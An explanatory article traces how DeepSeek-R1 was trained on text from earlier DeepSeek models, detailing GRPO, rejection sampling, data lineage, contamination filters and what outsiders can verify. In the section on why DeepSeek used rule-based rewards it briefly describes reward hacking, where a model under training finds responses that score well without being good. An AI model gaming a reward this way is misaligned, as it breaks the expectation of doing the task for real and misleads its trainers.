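# How DeepSeek-R1 was trained on the outputs of earlier DeepSeek models, and which steps outsiders can verify

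## The models, the training steps and the public record

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that generates a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released it in January 2025 with a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which reported results comparable to those of OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks. Other DeepSeek models generated most of the text the company used to fine-tune R1.

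The figures come from the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, which DeepSeek published in *Nature* in September 2025. R1's final fine-tuning set held 804,745 examples. An intermediate version of R1, which the company never released, generated about 600,000 of them. DeepSeek drew most of the rest from its general chat model, DeepSeek-V3, and that model's training data. The reasoning examples, which cover mathematics, code, science and logic, are much longer than the others. Multiplying the example counts by the average lengths puts them at about 94 percent of the text, a figure DeepSeek does not give itself.

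Anyone who wants to know where R1's way of reasoning came from has to trace the text that earlier models generated and later models were trained on. DeepSeek has published several of the models and a long description of the steps between them, but only a few samples of the text.

### How the training steps work

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine those probabilities. The first stage, pretraining, uses by far the most text, and in it the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of documents. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model behind everything described here, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens.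 A model at this stage continues text and may or may not answer a question. DeepSeek trained V3-Base further to make its chat model, DeepSeek-V3. R1 also starts from V3-Base, not from DeepSeek-V3.

The later steps are easiest to see on a single problem. One of the three complete training examples in DeepSeek's Nature supplement is a competition problem about a sum of square roots, and its answer is 12.

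In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model gets a problem and a finished response, and training raises the probability of each token in that response. The model learns to imitate the response's method, tone and habit of double-checking, as well as its mistakes. A person or another model has to supply the response.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own responses, so it doesn't need finished ones to learn from. In DeepSeek's runs, it generates 16 for each problem, and each response receives a score called a reward. For the square-root problem, a few lines of code can assign a reward of 1 if the final answer is 12 and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each score with the average of its group of 16, then makes the better responses more probable and the worse ones less probable. A poem has no correct answer to match, so its score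 comes from a reward model, a separate model used only to score responses.

Rejection sampling begins the same way, with several responses and a check, but it does not change the weights of the model being sampled. DeepSeek discards the wrong responses and saves the correct ones in a file. That file can then serve as SFT data for any model, not just the one that generated the responses.

The reasoning text before the answer is called the chain of thought. In the printed example, it runs to several pages and includes a false start, a second look ("Wait, that seems too simplified") and a final check of the arithmetic. A tidy solution follows. A model that trains on examples like this one trains on the reasoning as well as the answer, 12.

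Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another. DeepSeek mostly uses the word for six small models that it trained on R1's fine-tuning set, but two steps in R1's own training also fit this definition. At one point in the supplement, DeepSeek uses the word in this broader sense, describing R1-Zero's reasoning as "distilled and used to train other models".

### The chain of transfers

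DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning, to produce R1-Zero. R1-Zero did well on problems with checkable answers but was much weaker at writing and open-ended questions. Its reasoning was hard to read, partly because it switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek then used text generated by R1-Zero to start training a second model, which went through three checkpoints (saved states of a model during training) before becoming R1. DeepSeek calls these checkpoints Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3 in the later documents.

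The table follows the account in the supplement and in a revised version of the preprint, also titled *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

| Source model | What it produced | Filter or editor | Model trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3-Base | Its own answers to mathematics, coding, science and logic problems | Rules that check the answer and the format | R1-Zero |
| R1-Zero | Reasoning text for a few thousand "cold-start" examples | Filters for correctness and readability; rewriting by DeepSeek-V3 and human annotators | Dev1, starting from V3-Base |
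| Dev1 | Its own answers to reasoning problems | Rules, plus a reward for staying in one language | Dev2 |
| Dev2 | About 600,000 reasoning examples | Correct answers only, by rule or with DeepSeek-V3 as judge; hard-to-read ones removed | None directly; they go into the final fine-tuning set |
| DeepSeek-V3 | About 200,000 other examples (writing, factual questions, translation and so on), some reused from its own SFT data | Human annotators check outputs that have added reasoning | None directly; they go into the final fine-tuning set |
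| Dev2 and DeepSeek-V3 | The merged set of 804,745 examples | No further filter described | Dev3, starting again from V3-Base |
| Dev3 | Its own responses to reasoning and general prompts | Rules, the language reward, and reward models for helpfulness and safety | R1 |
| Dev2 and DeepSeek-V3 | The same set of roughly 800,000 examples | No further filter described | Six students built on Qwen and Llama models |

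According to DeepSeek's detailed account, the training samples for the student models, called DeepSeek-R1-Distill, came from Dev2 and DeepSeek-V3, before the finished R1 existed. The name implies that R1 itself generated the samples, and a passage a few dozen pages later in the supplement describes them as "800,000 samples generated with DeepSeek-R1".

The table omits a few smaller contributions. For example, DeepSeek-V2.5, an older chat model, wrote programs that generate test cases for coding problems, and those test cases helped determine which solutions counted as correct.

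### Two kinds of descent

A model's weight lineage is the series of earlier checkpoints that were trained further to produce it. Its data lineage is much wider and includes every model and person whose text or judgments shaped its training data.

R1's weights descend from V3-Base through Dev3. Once DeepSeek had its 800,000 examples, it went back to V3-Base and started over instead of continuing to train Dev2, the model that had generated most of them. The evidence for this restart is good, though it rests on DeepSeek's own account. In the first preprint, the company wrote that it used the new data to "retrain the DeepSeek-V3-Base model", and in the supplement's list of training settings it again names V3-Base as the starting point of both SFT stages. Only the overview in the revised preprint is ambiguous. There DeepSeek writes that it applied "rejection sampling and SFT once more", which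 a reader could easily take to mean more training of Dev2.

R1-Zero, Dev1 and Dev2 influenced R1 only through the text they generated. What R1-Zero learned in its 10,400 steps of RL could pass to Dev1 only if it appeared in R1-Zero's responses and remained after filtering and rewriting. Dev1 then had to learn it from the remaining text. The same was true between Dev2 and Dev3, with different filters.

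A model's habits can pass to a later model through the training examples it generates. DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero tends to use "we" or no first-person pronoun when solving problems, while R1 more often uses "I". DeepSeek had asked for a first-person perspective in the cold-start examples, which it used directly to train only Dev1. None of Dev1's weights are in R1. The "I" most likely passed from Dev1 to Dev2, and from there into the 600,000 reasoning examples. It may also have come from the other part of the set, for which DeepSeek asked DeepSeek-V3 to generate reasoning in a conversational tone.

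DeepSeek-V3 is part of R1's data lineage because it rewrote cold-start text, supplied examples, and judged other models' answers. Its judgments added no text to the training set, but they removed the answers it marked incorrect. The human annotators are also part of the data lineage.

The student models started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models, then trained on text from DeepSeek.

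### Four documents in thirteen months

DeepSeek published its account of the training in parts. The DeepSeek-V3 technical report of December 2024 covers V3-Base and the chat model made from it. The first R1 preprint followed in January 2025, with the R1-Zero result and an outline of the four-stage pipeline. The preprint gives little detail on some steps. For the cold-start data, DeepSeek listed approaches it had "explored", including prompting models with a long worked example and collecting readable R1-Zero outputs, but did not say what share of the data came from each.

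The Nature paper appeared on September 17, 2025, and most of what outsiders now know about the data comes from its supplement. DeepSeek gives the number of RL problems by subject, the number and average length of the SFT examples, the learning rates, and several of the prompts it used to have models rewrite or judge text. It reports using 147,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, R1 and the SFT data together, which comes to $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek also now specifies how it made the cold-start data. R1-Zero generated responses, filters selected some of them, and DeepSeek-V3 and human annotators rewrote those.

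The January 2026 copy of the revised preprint keeps the first preprint's title but is nearly a new document. Its appendices follow the order of the Nature supplement but are lettered instead of numbered. Its main text gives the settings for both of R1's RL stages and describes how DeepSeek built the reward models.

The versions sometimes report different numbers, so a number is of little use without its source. For example, DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. Accuracy rises during training from 15.6 percent to 71.0 percent in the first preprint, and from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent in the revised one.

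### What peer review changed

According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the DeepSeek team responded to peer reviewers' comments by clarifying technical details, including the kinds of data in the training set and the model's safety, and by toning down language that made the model sound human. Lewis Tunstall, one of the reviewers and a machine-learning engineer at Hugging Face (the main public site for sharing AI models), called the publication "a very welcome precedent". He said that if companies do not share most of the process, it is very hard to evaluate whether the systems pose risks.

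Comparing the versions gives an idea of what changed, though it cannot show which change answered which comment. DeepSeek writes in the supplement that it pretrained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data on purpose, but it acknowledges that some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI models. The supplement also includes the breakdown of the SFT data by subject and the three printed examples.

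DeepSeek's tone has changed, but not consistently. The company now warns that R1's first-person style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and it attributes the vivid reasoning to "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" rather than human-like intelligence. But the revised preprint still includes the well-known passage in which an intermediate version of R1-Zero interrupts itself with an "aha moment", and the remark that this was an aha moment for the researchers too.

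Reviewers can get a company to describe its data more fully, but they still don't have the data, and they cannot repeat 147,000 GPU-hours of training to check the description. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who also reviewed the paper, approves of the process ("that's how science is supposed to work") but considers it premature to draw conclusions about what goes on inside any DeepSeek model. The AI-governance researcher who wrote *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* was impressed by R1 and pleased to see it in a journal, but still published a critical review of the study's methods, ethics and scientific claims in *Discover Artificial Intelligence*.

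### What DeepSeek released

In the supplement's section "Open Weights, Code, and Data", DeepSeek lists the weights of R1, R1-Zero and the six students, all on Hugging Face. It had already released the weights of V3-Base and DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The code it lists is for running the model, not training it. The only data listed is a "data sample" in R1's GitHub repository, and the section doesn't give the sample's size or contents. Elsewhere, the supplement prints three of the 804,745 examples.

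DeepSeek does not provide the RL problems, the cold-start examples, the final fine-tuning set or the preference data used to train the reward models. It also does not provide Dev1, Dev2, Dev3, the reward models, the training code or the logs.

The public record covers only parts of the transfers in the table. For R1-Zero, outsiders can download the starting model and the finished model, but not the training problems or the sampled answers. For the students, they can likewise download the starting and finished models, but not the text used for training. For the step from R1-Zero to Dev1, only R1-Zero is available, and for the step from Dev1 to Dev2, neither model is. R1 is available, but Dev3, the model whose weights were trained further to produce it, is not.

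A link in the chain is verifiable if released material lets an outsider check that the stated input produced the stated output. Based on DeepSeek's list alone, no row of the table fully meets this standard, but some come much closer than others, and four grades distinguish them.

*Released* means that anyone can download the thing itself and examine it, as with the weights of R1-Zero.

*Described with numbers* covers items that DeepSeek withholds but gives figures for. For example, outsiders know that the final fine-tuning set contains 395,285 mathematics examples averaging 6,094 tokens each, but they cannot read them. Readers can still use such figures to check one passage against another, and a team attempting a replication can use them as targets.

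The grade *described in words* applies where DeepSeek explains a procedure but leaves out the quantities. For example, annotators rewrote R1-Zero's reasoning in a more conversational style, but the company does not say how many annotators there were or how many examples they rewrote. The pretraining text of V3-Base mostly falls in this grade too. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), credits the company with clarifying how it acquired the data, but finds it still unclear whether material such as the e-books came from DeepSeek's own crawling or from existing public datasets.

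*Undisclosed* means the documents omit the information entirely. For example, DeepSeek reports that it sampled "multiple" responses from Dev2 for each prompt and kept the correct ones, but it doesn't say how many it discarded.

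## DeepSeek-V3-Base and its pretraining text

Most of the computing behind R1 went into DeepSeek-V3-Base. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports 2.664 million GPU-hours for the base model's pretraining, about 18 times the 147,000 that DeepSeek later reported for R1-Zero, R1 and the SFT data together.

R1-Zero's training needed a starting model that sometimes gets hard problems right, because RL can only reward answers that the model generates. If all 16 responses to a problem are wrong, none of them beats the group average on correctness, and the model learns nothing about how to solve it. The chance of at least one correct response in 16 is 1 − (1 − p)^16, where p is the chance of solving the problem on a single try. This is about 81 percent if p is one in ten, but under 2 percent if p is one in a thousand. DeepSeek gives a similar account in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes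 reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in which pretraining equips V3-Base to generate "plausible solution candidates" and RL picks out and improves the good ones.

### What the base model could already solve

DeepSeek tested V3-Base before any further training. With four worked examples in the prompt, the model solved 61.6 percent of MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. With eight examples, it solved 89.3 percent of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Meta's largest base model at the time, Llama 3.1 405B, scored 49.0 and 83.5 percent on the same tests. DeepSeek ran all of these tests in its own evaluation framework.

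R1-Zero's training curves start from a similar level. On the hardest of the five MATH difficulty levels, accuracy rose from about 55 percent at the start of RL to about 90 percent at the end. On the next level down, it rose from about 78 to 95 percent. So V3-Base could already solve more than half of the hardest MATH problems before RL, though it did much worse on the AIME.

DeepSeek considers the size of the base model very important to the success of RL. Its early RL experiments with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful gains on the AIME, because the models' responses became repetitive as they grew longer. Models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did improve. But size can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek also ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model specialised in mathematics, and it reached 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's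 own instruction-trained version.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested the effect of pretraining text more directly. They ran the same kind of RL on three versions of one small Llama model and averaged the scores on five mathematics benchmarks. The original version went from 3.3 to 6.8 percent. A version with extra pretraining on mathematical text went from 6.0 to 14.8. The third version, trained further on questions joined to their answers, went from 0.14 to 20.7. It had the lowest score before RL and the highest after, so a base model's test score can be a poor guide to its score after RL. The pretraining text matters a great deal, and only DeepSeek knows what text V3-Base was trained on.

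### What DeepSeek discloses about the text

In the short data section of the V3 report, DeepSeek says it used a larger share of mathematics and programming text than for the previous generation, DeepSeek-V2, added languages beyond English and Chinese, and cut down on redundant text. The rest covers technique, such as how DeepSeek packs documents together and splits text into tokens. DeepSeek names no sources there, gives no cutoff date and states no policy on text written by AI models.

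The company filled in some of this nine months later, in the Nature supplement. It claims that it used only web pages and e-books and deliberately added no synthetic data (text that a model generates for use in training). It gives the model's knowledge cutoff as July 2024. It also describes the text as mostly Chinese and English, and suggests this may be why R1-Zero mixed the two languages. The earlier report doesn't contradict any of this, but has too little detail to confirm it.

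The supplement's passage on removing test questions mentions filtering "web pages and GitHub files", which fits badly with its description of the pretraining data as plain web pages and e-books. A file from GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, is not an e-book or, on an ordinary reading, a plain web page. DeepSeek may simply have counted anything it crawled from the site as web text. The difference still matters a little, because people also use GitHub to share datasets, including ones generated by language models.

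### AI-written text in the crawl

DeepSeek says the web pages in its pretraining data contain a "significant" number of OpenAI-generated answers, and accepts that V3-Base may have acquired knowledge from OpenAI's models indirectly. It doesn't give the number of answers or their share of the total, or explain how it recognised them or whether it tried to remove them. By DeepSeek's own account, OpenAI's models are therefore part of R1's data lineage, through pages that other people published. A later section covers the separate dispute over whether anyone at DeepSeek also copied such outputs on purpose.

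OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. If V3-Base's pretraining text really ends in July, the OpenAI answers in it came from earlier chat models, which usually gave solutions fairly directly. V3-Base could have learned facts and methods from those answers, but probably not long chains of reasoning like o1's.

DeepSeek gives a narrower assurance about the "cooldown", the late part of pretraining in which the learning rate falls. Developers often save their most carefully chosen text for this stage. DeepSeek writes that it did not intentionally include synthetic data generated by OpenAI in the cooldown, and that all the text came from web crawling. It is unclear which part of training DeepSeek means. In the V3 report, the learning rate is constant for most of the first 10 trillion tokens, falls to a tenth of its value over the next 4.3 trillion, and drops again within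 the last 500 billion. The report gives this schedule but not the mix of text at each point.

One piece of outside evidence on the claim about synthetic data mildly favours DeepSeek. Liu and colleagues gave six base models bare questions, with no instruction to answer them, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judge whether each model answered or just continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time, which made the researchers suspect that Alibaba had pretrained them on questions joined with their answers. V3-Base answered least often of the six, and the researchers called it "a nearly pure base model". The test would probably have detected a large amount of chat-style training data, but not a modest number of AI-written pages among 14.8 trillion tokens.

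### Keeping test questions out

If V3-Base's pretraining text had included the benchmark problems and their solutions, R1's scores would partly reflect memorization. To prevent this, DeepSeek removed any segment of the pretraining text that shared a 10-gram, a run of ten consecutive units of text, with a test question or its reference solution. It reports removing about six million texts in mathematics alone. For the later training stages, it took its mathematics SFT data and RL problems only from competitions held before 2023 and applied the same filter to them.

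DeepSeek acknowledges that this method does not catch paraphrases. For example, someone on a forum might restate a problem that begins "If a > 1, then the sum of the real solutions of" as "let a be bigger than one and add up every real x that works". The two versions share no run of ten words, so the forum post would stay in the training text, along with any solution that follows it. A Chinese translation of the problem would also stay in.

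The company concludes that benchmarks released before 2024, which include MATH, may be contaminated. The dates suggest the warning should also cover the 2024 AIME, the source of R1's best-known score. That exam took place in January and February 2024, about five months before the stated cutoff. Its problems were online in time for the crawl, and only the 10-gram filter could have kept them out of V3-Base's training text. A competition held after the cutoff, such as the 2024 Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad, is a better check. R1 scored 78.8 percent on that and 79.8 percent on the AIME. The exams differ in difficulty, so the comparison is loose, but memorised answers don't seem to explain most of R1's score.

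DeepSeek designed this filter to find test questions, not AI-written text, so an original problem with a solution written by ChatGPT would pass.

### Reflection before reinforcement learning

In the revised preprint of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek credits RL with "the emergent development of advanced reasoning patterns, such as self-reflection" and writes that it never explicitly taught the model how to reason. Its best-known example is R1-Zero's "aha moment".

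Liu and colleagues checked whether V3-Base showed self-reflection before any RL. They hosted the model themselves and gave it 500 questions from the MATH training set, using the same prompt wording that DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero. They drew eight responses per question at each of ten temperatures (settings that control how randomly the model picks each token), for a total of 40,000 responses per model. They then searched the responses for 15 words and phrases, such as "recheck", "think again" and "go over the steps". They also had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response contained reflection, with or without those words.

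Both methods made mistakes. The word list flagged a response in which "check again" was only a step in a search procedure, and GPT-4o-mini labeled a plain calculation as reflection. The researchers therefore combined the two methods and counted a question if at least one of its eight responses showed reflection. They report "a decent amount" of reflection from V3-Base and give the counts only in a chart.

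Their printed examples are easier to judge. In one, V3-Base writes "Aha!" when it spots a trigonometric identity, which marks a new idea rather than a correction. In another, about Pascal's triangle, it writes "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then gives a correct formula. The stage direction reads like a forum post or chat log, so the model may well have learned this way of correcting itself from ordinary web text.

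Studies of other models also found reflection before RL, though it was sometimes very rare. *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found it in about 0.6 percent of one pretrained model's responses to MATH problems. Even that could be enough for RL to reinforce, because each step of R1-Zero's training scored 512 responses, and at that rate about three of them would contain reflection. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), a team at Essential AI gave a partly pretrained OLMo-2 model its own incorrect reasoning followed by the word "Wait,". The model continued with "I think I got it wrong" and corrected itself. This is weaker evidence that models reflect spontaneously, because the researchers supplied the "Wait,".

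### What reinforcement learning added

These results rule out the strongest version of DeepSeek's claim, that V3-Base had no self-reflection until RL created it. They don't establish how much RL changed, though it clearly changed a lot. Liu and colleagues ran R1-Zero on the same questions and found more frequent reflection and far longer responses. Its correct responses averaged 4,965 characters, against 621 for V3-Base. R1-Zero also solved most of the problems that V3-Base got wrong.

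The longer responses make DeepSeek's own measurements harder to interpret. The company counted ten reflective words, including "but", "however" and "check", and found that they became five to seven times as common over R1-Zero's training. By Liu and colleagues' figures, responses became about eight times as long. If both measurements are roughly right, R1-Zero wrote more text than V3-Base but did not use these words at a higher rate. The two teams measured different samples, so this is only a rough comparison.

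DeepSeek reports that the word "wait" was nearly absent early in R1-Zero's training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and rose sharply after step 8,000. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied where this word comes from in models with better-documented histories. They compared 18 cases in which developers had applied RL directly to a base model that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet in 17 of the 18 cases the word stayed below 0.05 uses per thousand tokens. In OLMo-3, whose developers published checkpoints from every stage, the rate was 0.04 after the main pretraining. It rose to 4.03 after a later stage that included reasoning traces, and RL then roughly tripled it.

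R1-Zero looks most like the one exception among the 18, a model built on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, and RL raised the rate to 0.29 per thousand. Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was already latent, because Alibaba had added more reasoning text and synthetic data during pretraining. The same could be true of V3-Base. In the Nature supplement, DeepSeek infers from the amount of mathematics and code in the pretraining text that V3-Base had seen "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". But Kou and colleagues' RL results come from models of at most 32 billion parameters. V3-Base has 671 billion, and a model that much larger might learn to use the word in a way that small ones don't.

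DeepSeek's best counter-evidence is its experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B. It chose that model because Alibaba had released it in August 2024, a month before o1, and argues that the model's training data therefore could not have included any reasoning trajectories. The release date rules out text copied from o1, but not worked solutions, forum discussions or the other kinds of reasoning text that DeepSeek says V3-Base was trained on. The published result is also an accuracy score, which doesn't show whether the model began to reflect.

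Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied RL to a range of open base models in *SimpleRL-Zoo* and concluded that it does more than rerank answers the base models could already give. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' findings. RL can teach a model when to use a behavior it already had and how to sustain its reasoning for thousands of tokens, which could let it solve problems the base model almost never solved. Reflection may account for only a small part of the gain, though. Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, drew 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. In nearly half of the comparisons, the reflective responses were no more accurate.

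R1's data lineage therefore starts before R1-Zero. Some of the self-correction that DeepSeek later collected from R1-Zero probably came from the pages V3-Base was trained on, whether people or earlier AI models wrote them.

The weights of V3-Base are *released*, so anyone with enough hardware can repeat Liu and colleagues' test or measure how often the model writes "wait", a word they left off their list because it produced too many false positives. The pretraining text is only *described in words*, so outsiders cannot search it for AIME problems, estimate the share of AI-written answers or look for reasoning traces. DeepSeek also released only the final checkpoint from pretraining, so nobody outside the company can find the stage at which the habit appeared, as Kou and colleagues did for OLMo-3.

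## R1-Zero: reinforcement learning as a source of reasoning text

R1-Zero was trained on its own responses. It generated about 5.3 million of them during the run, based on the batch sizes in the revised preprint of *DeepSeek-R1* (10,400 steps of 512 responses each). DeepSeek doesn't state the total itself.

### One training step

Each training step used 32 problems. DeepSeek put each problem into a short template describing a conversation in which an assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then answers, with tags around each part. DeepSeek deliberately left out any mention of checking, reflection or trying a second method, to see what would develop without such hints. But the template does ask for reasoning before the answer, so the model didn't have to discover through rewards that it should reason first.

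The model generates 16 responses to each problem, 512 in all. DeepSeek sets the temperature to 1, so the model samples each token with the probability it assigns to that token, and the 16 responses differ. Programs then give each response two rewards, which DeepSeek adds with equal weight. The accuracy reward is 1 or 0 for a mathematics answer, and for code it depends on how the solution performs on test cases. The format reward goes to responses that keep their reasoning inside the right tags.

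Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) converts the 16 rewards for a problem into 16 "advantages":

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_16)) / std(r_1, …, r_16)

Here r_i is the reward for response i, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the group's rewards spread around their mean. If 4 of the 16 responses are correct, and we ignore the format reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct response then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or −0.58. The advantages set the direction and strength of the update for each response.

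Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare results more weight. A single correct response among 16 has an advantage of +3.87, and a single wrong one has −3.87. When the responses in a group are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from them about solving the problem. As training goes on, the easy problems stop contributing and some that were previously too hard start to.

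The model can learn the layout from the format reward even when all its answers to a problem are wrong. If 8 of 16 wrong responses use the tags properly, those 8 have an advantage of +1 and the others have −1, assuming the format reward is also 1 or 0 (DeepSeek doesn't give its size). On the same assumption, a wrong answer in the right tags scores as much as a right answer without them.

### How GRPO limits each update

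In each round, the model generates 8,192 responses, which DeepSeek splits at random into 16 batches. Each batch gives one update, or step, so the 10,400 steps amount to 650 rounds. This fits the figure of 32 problems per step only if all 16 responses to a problem stay in the same batch. By the last batch of a round, the weights have already changed 15 times since the model generated the responses.

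GRPO corrects for this by multiplying each advantage by a ratio, the probability of the response under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. The clip ratio, ε, limits the effect of this ratio so that no single good response changes the model too much. DeepSeek warns that a low ε stops the model learning from many tokens and a high one can make training unstable. It reports a value of 10 for R1's first RL stage, which is very loose because a good response can become 11 times as probable before the limit applies. It reports no value for R1-Zero.

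GRPO also subtracts a penalty when the model drifts from a reference copy of itself. If x is the probability of a response under the reference copy divided by its probability under the current model, the penalty is x − log x − 1, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. DeepSeek gave this penalty a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. If the first reference copy was V3-Base, as is usual, the penalty discouraged drift from V3-Base for only the first 400 of 10,400 steps, and nothing in the objective favored V3-Base's way of writing after that.

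The better-known alternative, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. DeepSeek argues in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that such predictions are especially hard for long reasoning, because the model may later retract what it wrote at the start. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. When DeepSeek compared the two on MATH with a 16-billion-parameter coding model, PPO did much worse than GRPO at its usual setting but almost as well after tuning. On that evidence, GRPO's main benefit is that it needs less computing and is easier to run, not that it clearly produces better models.

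### Why DeepSeek used rules

DeepSeek did not use a reward model to score the responses because it had found that doing so in long RL runs leads to reward hacking, where the model being trained finds responses that score well without being good. Retraining the reward model to stop this takes more computing. DeepSeek also tried rewarding individual reasoning steps but gave up because it was hard to define a step and harder to judge whether one was correct, and the model judging the steps could also be hacked.

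The rewards for R1-Zero depend on the final answer and the tags, not on whether the reasoning is valid, whether a person can follow it, or whether it stays in one language. The rewards therefore did not penalize R1-Zero when it later began mixing English and Chinese.

This is a weak check on reasoning, as multiple-choice questions show. DeepSeek's science problems have four to eight options. A model that guesses blindly on a four-option question gets 4 of 16 responses right on average. With 4 right, as in the worked example, each correct response has an advantage of +1.73, whatever its reasoning. Lucky guesses don't favor any particular way of reasoning, so over thousands of problems they should mostly add noise. Flawed reasoning that reliably reaches the right option is worse, because training reinforces it just as much as sound reasoning. DeepSeek doesn't report checking how often this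 happened.

### Training on its own text

When a response has a positive advantage, the update works much like supervised fine-tuning on that response. The main differences are that the model generated the response itself, the advantage sets the strength of the update, and training also makes wrong responses less likely. STaR, an older method, is even closer to supervised fine-tuning because it uses rejection sampling to select the model's own correct responses and then fine-tunes the model on them.

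R1-Zero learned from text written by earlier versions of itself. The model generated each round's responses with the weights from the previous round, and DeepSeek trained on those responses only once. If V3-Base occasionally rechecked a calculation and this led to more correct answers, later versions would recheck more often, which would give later rounds more examples of rechecking to reinforce.

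People still had to supply the problems and a way to check the answers. In the first preprint of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek said it aimed to develop reasoning "without any supervised data", which is too strong, since a reference answer is a label. In the revised preprint, it claims only that RL removes the need for reasoning examples labeled by people, which is fair. For a competition problem with the answer 12, the only outside help the model gets is a score based on that number.

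DeepSeek skipped SFT because it suspected that human-written solutions would limit what the model tried. Such solutions often leave out the second thoughts and checks that went into solving the problem. In the supplement, DeepSeek claims to "demonstrate" that they limit the model, but R1-Zero's success shows only that RL can work without SFT. To show that SFT hinders RL, DeepSeek would need a second run on the same problems, starting from a model fine-tuned on ordinary human solutions, and it reports no such run for V3-Base.

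### The problems and where their answers came from

DeepSeek lists four sets of reasoning problems, all in Chinese or English.

| Set | Number of problems | Content | Accuracy check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Exam and competition problems, from regional contests to international Olympiads | Match with a reference number, expression or equation |
| Code | 17,000 | Programming-contest problems and bugs to fix | Test cases |
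| Science (STEM) | 22,000 | Multiple-choice questions, nearly half of them on chemistry | Match with the correct option |
| Logic | 15,000 | Puzzles from the web and computer-generated ones | Match with an option or a number |

The entry for code in DeepSeek's table doesn't match the text below the table, which lists 17,000 contest problems "along with" 8,000 bug-fixing problems. That would make 25,000.

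DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on problems with short final answers and left out mathematical proofs, because a program can't easily check whether a proof is right. DeepSeek doesn't explain how it obtained the reference answers in mathematics. Most of them probably came with the problems, since competition organizers usually publish the answers. DeepSeek names public textbooks and online repositories as sources for the science questions in R1's later fine-tuning set, but it names no sources for the RL set.

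DeepSeek made some of the logic problems from contest programming problems, using a published method to turn them and their test inputs and outputs into reasoning questions. The answers come from the test data, so no person had to write them. Other logic problems include ciphers, the "24 game" (combining given numbers to make 24) and Zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives in which house.

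The bug-fixing problems come from real GitHub issues, each with faulty code and tests that the code fails. The test cases for the contest problems are harder to trace. Codeforces and AtCoder don't publish their original tests. In its account of the cold-start data, DeepSeek reports that DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote programs that supplied tests for 7,655 problems from the two sites. DeepSeek doesn't say whether R1-Zero trained on the same problems with the same tests. If R1-Zero did, some of its training data also came from DeepSeek-V2.5.

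DeepSeek also never gives the proportions of the four sets in the mix, or says explicitly that R1-Zero trained on all of them. The revised preprint's description of R1-Zero's rewards mentions mathematics, coding and logic but not science.

### The run and its results

The run took 512 of Nvidia's H800 GPUs about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. That averages about 69 seconds of GPU time per response, including generation, scoring and training. DeepSeek estimates the cost at $202,000, based on an assumed rental price. These figures leave out DeepSeek's preparatory experiments, which used a model of about 30 billion parameters on older A100 GPUs.

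R1-Zero's final score on AIME 2024 was 77.9 percent when DeepSeek averaged over single responses, and 86.7 percent, or 26 of the 30 problems, when it took the most common answer among several responses to each problem. Human competitors average 37.8 percent. The supplement also reports scores on many other tests, and a selection of them shows R1-Zero's strengths and weaknesses as a source of training data for R1.

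| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (percent) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad 2024 (percent) | 43.2 | 88.1 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (percent) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming contests (percent) | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot, editing existing code (percent) | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 |
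| IF-Eval, following exact instructions (percent) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |
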